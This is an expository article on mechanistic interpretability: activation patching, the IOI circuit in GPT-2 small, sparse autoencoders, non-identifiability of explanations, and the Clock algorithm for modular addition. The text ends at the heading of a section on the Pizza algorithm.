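# How Far Findings in Mechanistic Interpretability Generalize, and What Counts as Evidence for Them

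## What interpretability studies claim, and the ways a claim can fail to generalize

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal components and computations that produce it. A typical finding describes which parts of one network perform one task and how those parts are connected. Many of the best-known findings come from a single small model, a narrow set of inputs and one method of analysis, and researchers disagree about how far they hold elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network, the field's aim, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. An explanation that fits only the inputs on which researchers found it falls short of that definition.

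### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. Most interpretability research concerns transformers, which are networks that process the tokens in a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it.

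Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last word of a sentence assigns attention weights to the earlier words and copies information from those with the largest weights; researchers say it "attends" to them. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately and consists of neurons, units that each output one number. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

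GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

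### Patching and ablation

To find out which heads matter, researchers change activations and watch the output. Activation patching uses a clean prompt, such as the one above, and a corrupted prompt that differs in a chosen respect. Here the corrupted prompt could replace "John gave" with "Mary gave", which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then reruns it on one prompt, replacing one component's output with its saved value from the other. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes a single such patch and notes that research experiments sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

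Invented numbers show the arithmetic:

| Run (all numbers invented) | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| Corrupted prompt, with one head's clean output | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, with the same head's corrupted output | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2 |

The difference is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 5. Copying the head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the difference to 0, which restores 40% of the gap. Copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the difference to 2, a loss of only 20% of the gap.

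Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two directions can disagree. Denoising, which copies an activation from the clean run to the corrupted one, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction and tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Noising one of two heads has no effect if either can do the job alone, and denoising one has no effect if the job needs both. In the invented case, a second head that partly compensates would account for the smaller loss.

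The logit difference can also be misleading. In the table, the patch raises "Mary" by 1 and lowers "John" by 1. A patch that left "Mary" at 11 and lowered "John" to 11 would give the same difference of 0, but only by weakening the model's existing answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each logit separately. Patching also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. It misses a head that detects that some name should come next, because that head behaves the same way on both prompts.

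Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or by replacing it with the average over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation). Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value, so they used mean ablation. They averaged over sentences that kept the grammar of the IOI templates but contained three unrelated names, so the average carried no information about which name was repeated.

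### The IOI circuit and its three tests

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit more cautiously as a small part of the network that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task. They accept that a circuit defined this way depends on the method used to find it.

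Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small solves the IOI task in three steps. It identifies the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the name that remains. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
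| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repeat by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name to which they attend |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are ablated |

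"Interpretability in the Wild" found these heads by working backwards from the output, patching one path at a time to identify heads that directly changed the logits, then heads that fed those, and so on. To check the name movers' role, it calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry one signal about the identity of the repeated name and another about its position. Patching in outputs with both signals reversed changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John".

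Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit in three ways. One test was for faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. When they ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A high faithfulness score is weak evidence on its own, because a stripped-down circuit with 13 heads, half as many as in the original circuit, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

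Completeness is a stricter requirement. The circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same heads are ablated in both. Ablating all three name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A circuit without those backup heads would have failed under the same ablation. The 26-head circuit and the model stayed close when the ablated heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But a search that added heads one by one to widen the gap produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and the paper could not explain what the circuit was missing.

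The last test, minimality, checks whether the circuit contains superfluous heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose that head's contribution. All 26 heads had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some had little more. All the tests left the MLP blocks intact. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all the blocks after the first together destroyed the behaviour. The circuit therefore describes the attention heads and leaves part of the computation unexplained.

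### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Some studies start from a concept and look for it in the activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a name has already occurred. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only for generating hypotheses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a chatbot's refusals as an example. If a probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse a request, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. The claim that changing the activations changes refusals requires an intervention, and even a successful intervention supports it only under the conditions tested.

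Other studies try to discover the network's units without naming them in advance. Single neurons make poor units because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. This can work if few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ passes through two steps:

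$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}$$

The rows of the matrix $M$ are the dictionary directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $\mathbf{c}$ gives the strength of each direction, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

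The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. This term pushes most strengths to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that a larger $\alpha$ makes the descriptions sparser and easier to interpret but the reconstructions less accurate. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this two-part loss, with separate matrices for encoding and decoding.

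An SAE feature is one direction in the dictionary, and researchers usually label it by looking at the inputs that activate it. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write the labels, then tested how well each label predicted the feature's activity on other text. For the first five features of one dictionary, the correlations between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so a plausible label can be a poor predictor. On average, though, the features scored well above neurons and other decompositions in the earlier layers. Cunningham and colleagues also patched SAE features in the model Pythia-410M on the IOI task. They needed fewer patches to change the output by a given amount than with principal components, a standard way of splitting data into directions. Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are the units of the network's own computation.

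### Two kinds of validity and five questions

A study has internal validity if it supports its claim about the model and data it examined, and external validity if the finding also holds for other inputs, models and methods. The failures in the completeness test bear on internal validity because they concern GPT-2 small on the study's own sentences. Whether any other model has name movers is a question of external validity.

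*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares the problem of external validity to sampling in cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialized countries have long been overrepresented. Interpretability researchers likewise study particular models and hope to learn about models in general, but nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. A finding from the models studied might not hold for other inputs, with another training seed, in a larger or different model, under another method of analysis, or in practical use.

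Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts that produced them. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit slightly beyond its original distribution by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. This should confuse a model that relies on detecting the repeated name, and it did. The average logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead did not hurt performance. The circuit therefore predicted a failure on new inputs but did not fully explain it, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. Later studies have found that the circuit itself is unstable across inputs and analysis choices.

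Two models with the same architecture and training data can still differ in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions of Pythia-14M, a very small model in the Pythia family, trained with different seeds, on their ability to resolve ambiguous words. The ability developed in much the same way in each, but the layer with the most important heads varied. A claim about the head at a specific layer and position is therefore unlikely to hold across seeds, and Trott notes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary anyway. A claim that some head performs a given function, regardless of its location, is more likely to hold.

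Wang and colleagues examined only one other model, the larger GPT-2 medium, and only in a preliminary way. It too had a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues observe that nearly all work in the field has dealt with three model families, namely convolutional image networks, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. They consider it an open question whether the findings transfer to other families.

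The method of analysis can change the result even when the model and task are the same. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested different ways of corrupting prompts and different output measures on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could lead to different interpretability results. If a circuit appears under one choice of ablation but not another, the finding may partly reflect the procedure.

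Practical use means applying a finding outside the experiment that produced it. Researchers often try this through steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues describe a recurring problem in which a probe finds a direction that accurately predicts a concept, but steering along it does not reliably change behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues set a higher standard, asking that methods based on interpretability compete with the best alternatives on real tasks. The confusing IOI sentences are a modest practical success by comparison, though the IOI paper concedes that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort.

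### Why small models became the standard subjects

The most obvious reason is the amount of compute required. Each patch normally takes a separate run of the model, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at each position of a 15-token sentence takes 2,160 runs for a single pair of prompts, and a study averages over many pairs. Larger models have more components to test, and each run takes more compute.

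Researchers also need the model's weights, because patching and SAE training require its activations. A company that sells access to a model through an interface returns text, not activations. GPT-2 and the Pythia models are free to download. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, at 16 points in training, using a 2022 Mac laptop and a public software library.

Each study of a familiar model then makes the next one easier, because researchers can check new results against older ones and reuse code. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits IOI in GPT-2 small partly because its findings can be compared with an existing literature on the circuit, and partly because the task has a single-token answer that is easy to score.

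Biologists have long studied fruit flies and mice as "model organisms", and interpretability researchers have borrowed the term. Wang and colleagues used the comparison to defend their close study of one task in one model, which they expected to reveal phenomena that occur more widely. Sharkey and colleagues list what an ideal model organism would offer, including open weights and training data, low cost, several random seeds and a resemblance to a broad range of other systems. They report that the field has not agreed on one and that the models in common use meet only some of the criteria.

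## Theory: whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

The 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and its 13-head version both scored well on faithfulness, so faithfulness alone was not enough to choose between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data and a model's assumptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability by calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an "equivalence class" if the available evidence cannot distinguish between them. More evidence of the same kind does not shrink such a set, because its members all predict the same results.

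### Many fits and many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces the problem to two causes. Underspecification means many explanations fit the same data. It mainly affects methods that look for patterns without intervening, such as probes and SAEs, because many classifiers or dictionaries can fit one set of activations about equally well. Overdetermination means the network contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation, patching and circuit discovery. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by using only very simple probes. To deal with overdetermination, they need more varied interventions.

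An appendix to the paper describes a network with two pathways. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit that leaves out a unit fixes it at 0, so intervening on that unit has no effect in the circuit.

| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
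| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest of these leaves a tie between A and B, which no rule that treats the two units alike can break. Setting each unit to 1 in turn singles out the circuit with both units, because only that circuit matches the network in every column. This test works because the researcher already knows where the two pathways are. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

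In the same network, a researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, because either can carry the signal alone. This kind of compensation, called the hydra effect, also occurs in trained language models, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

### The dead salmon and the random network

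In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand independent tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives. A multiple-comparison correction makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

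"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" repeats the exercise on BERT, a text model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations at each layer and split them into principal components. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% threshold. A probe on the same network's activations also predicted sentiment on held-out sentences with some accuracy.

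The correlations are individually weak, so a multiple-comparison correction removes them. The probe needs a different control because its accuracy can reflect real information. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn which words tend to occur in good reviews. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

The paper separates four kinds of failure, which researchers often lump together as "fragility":

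| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or lacks a statistical correction | The uncorrected correlations in random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear probe for information that the network stores non-linearly |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The circuits with only A or only B |
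| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | Reporting that a network computes a concept because a probe can decode it |

To deal with much of the mismatch problem, the paper proposes comparing each finding with null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies, and calculates

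$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On a larger sample of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomized copies in this test kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors the network starts with), and only the later layers were randomized. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Randomized layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers scored significantly above that baseline.

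Comparison with random networks therefore rules out some findings but not others. It is useful beyond probes, since other researchers have found that SAEs trained on random transformers also yield features that look interpretable. But outperforming a random network shows only that training added something. If several incompatible explanations all pass this test, the researcher still has to choose among them.

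### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues measured how many explanations can remain by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of neurons and connections as its own network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every consistent way to interpret the neurons as logic gates. To see how one circuit can have several interpretations, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

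The second search began with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match with an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm with the value it takes on a different input, makes the corresponding replacement in the network by activation patching, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The search found 159 mappings from the algorithms to the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

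The counts somewhat exaggerate the variety, because circuits that differ in only one connection are counted separately. The 85 circuits may not be 85 different accounts of how the network works. The perfect scores for both algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the two algorithms reach the answer by different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many such networks on various logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

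It is unclear what this implies for language models, which are far larger but also learn many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues checked one larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They accept that the problem might shrink in real models, but argue that anyone who believes this must show why.

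They conclude that the field's current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, even when researchers choose the sparsest circuit. They suggest using stricter causal criteria, validating explanations with several complementary tests, or stating the practical purpose an explanation serves. They also doubt that uniqueness is always attainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

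### When any algorithm fits any network

The algorithm search is based on a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on matching parts of the network. An alignment map specifies which parts match. The simplest map assigns each variable to a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard method, instead learns a linear map, in effect a rotation, so a variable can correspond to a direction spread over many neurons. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

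Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the theory loses its content. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes any network a perfect match for any algorithm that solves the same task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as the set of all finite texts does.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
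- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex map can recover the whole input from that activation, run the algorithm itself and choose an activation that leads to the required output. Every candidate algorithm then counts as implemented by the network, so showing that the network implements one of them does not rule out the others.

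Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the IOI task, using Pythia-410M, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times. A complex non-linear map reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, including on the random starting weights. It also worked on smaller Pythia models that never learned the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

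Allowing only linear maps makes a match somewhat more informative. On Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and evidence is accumulating that they store some of it non-linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

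Explanations can also be tested on new inputs. The non-linear maps worked on held-out sentences but failed on sentences with names absent from training. A map that works only for familiar names has probably memorized something about them. Success on new names would rule out this form of memorization, but it would not prove that an explanation is unique.

### A patch that works along an unused direction

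DAS can mislead even with linear maps. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an "interpretability illusion" that arises when researchers patch one direction of an activation and leave the rest alone. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$\mathbf{a}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad p_A = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_A, \quad p_B = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_B$$

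A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and the output equals the second coordinate. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network reads it, so it is disconnected. The second determines the output but is 0 on both prompts, so it is dormant. Neither coordinate carries information from the prompt to the output.

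We now patch along the diagonal $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are $p_A = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $p_B = -1/\sqrt{2}$. Their difference is $\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying it by $\mathbf{v}$ gives (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1.

| What is copied from A into B | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
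| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The first diagonal seems to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts, yet copying the entire activation does nothing. Patching along the diagonal activates the dormant coordinate because the prompts differ in the disconnected one. The last row could also mean that the activation contains two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this interpretation but think it unlikely as a general account, because by their analysis almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

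They found a case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names. Patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They do not reject the method altogether. In the residual stream, DAS found a direction for the same information, and further experiments supported that direction's role in the model's computation.

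Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. One of their objections is that the test Makelov and colleagues used can reject a good explanation. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights map to zero, then checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units with the values ($x$, 0, $x$), which the output layer multiplies by 0, 2 and 1. The third unit carries the signal, so its direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, as expected. After the removal, the direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2) and patching gives only 1.8, so the direction fails the test.

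This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. A footnote in the reply states the opposite, that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. But with a single output, every direction that has any effect reduces to the same vector. The test therefore cannot tell good directions from bad ones in this example, so the example does not show that the test works.

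The other objections are stronger. The MLP direction produced the predicted answer on only 4.2% of interventions, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. A 50% drop in the logit difference can leave behaviour unchanged, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and never tested it on others. When they reran the IOI analysis, they got about the same results as Makelov and colleagues, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups thus agree on where GPT-2 small keeps the name position and disagree mainly on what to call the effect in the MLP. Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, also joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) for the conference version of *Is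 This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

The underlying worry remains even though the original example is weak. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with that of copying the whole activation, which involves no learning. In the disputed MLP layer, the effect is 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole activation. Larger effects from learned directions are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation.

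Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first approximation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect, as with the two diagonals in the table. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so it favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore not evidence that the network normally uses that direction. Researchers can detect the excess with little extra computation by also patching the whole activation.

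### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Many of these disputes arise because a claim is stronger than the experiment behind it. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. For their example of a chatbot's refusals, the levels work out as follows:

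| Level | Question | Claim that a positive answer supports | Claim that it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in this layer predict refusal? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusals? | The change alters refusals under the tested conditions | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or the change works on new kinds of attack |
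| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, would a given change have caused a refusal? | The change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change works on other prompts |

SAEs and automatically written feature labels provide evidence of association, while ablation and patching provide evidence about the effects of interventions. If patching a set of heads changes the output, those heads are sufficient to shift it. Researchers often then describe them as the mechanism, which implies that the output would have been different without them and that no other heads could have produced the same change. In the network with units A and B, setting A to 1 changes the output, but the network can produce the same output without A.

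Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else equal, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To learn whether the chatbot would have refused if it had classified the request as harmful, a researcher must know which change in activations amounts to that classification and which other activations to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching gives the correct counterfactual answer.

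### Whether a useful explanation has to be unique

A pragmatist can accept all of this but argue that rival explanations may not matter if the one we have predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and read the reply by Wu and colleagues as partly a defence of it. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" also sides with the pragmatists, arguing that no single explanation is correct for every purpose.

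The network with units A and B shows that the answer works only for questions on which the rival explanations agree. The circuits with A, with B and with both all predict the output perfectly on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who only wants to predict the output can use any of them. But a researcher who wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1, and who believes the circuit contains only A, will disable A and find that nothing has changed.

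The same difficulty arises in real networks when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues point to edits of a model's factual knowledge that revert when a user paraphrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. They direct the argument at a pragmatic programme that judges methods by success on well-chosen test tasks. They argue that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail at the real goal.

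Joshi and colleagues propose that different uses need different degrees of uniqueness, so researchers do not always need to find one true explanation. A yes-or-no classifier can work with any of a large family of equivalent descriptions of the activations. Steering requires researchers to locate at least the group of directions that belongs to a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires them to isolate the individual element. A pragmatist therefore has to know which explanations remain possible and whether they have different implications for the intended use. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" recommends reporting the whole set of surviving explanations, which for the small network would mean stating that either pathway suffices.

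## Toy networks: rival explanations of the same small model

Small networks that learn arithmetic are the most favourable case for mechanistic interpretability, because the task has an exact definition and researchers can check every input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Each number can be anything from 0 to 112, so there are only 12,769 possible pairs. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Since researchers can check a finding on every pair, they don't have to wonder whether it holds for other inputs, as they do with the IOI circuit. They have nonetheless given conflicting accounts of how such networks work.

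### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles, like hours on a clock face. Researchers now call this the Clock algorithm. To add $a$ and $b$ modulo $P$, the network converts each number $n$ into the pair $\cos wn$ and $\sin wn$. Here $w = 2\pi k/P$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The network then combines the pairs according to two identities:

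$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally, it gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30°. Adding 10 and 5, which should give 3, works as follows:

1. The number 10 becomes 300°, or (0.5, −0.866), and 5 becomes 150°, or (−0.866, 0.5).
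2. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0, and the sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.
3. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, the position of 3.
4. The logit is 1 for the answer 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers, which on a circle of 113 numbers would score 0.998 against its 1. Networks therefore add up several frequencies. On a 12-hour clock where the correct answer is 3, using $k = 5$ makes each hour a 150° step around the circle, so 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores for $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1.

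The main network Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies. A weighted sum of their cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to answer unseen ones correctly. Measurements of the five frequencies earlier in training showed that the general method had formed gradually before the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking progress.

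### The Pizza algorithm

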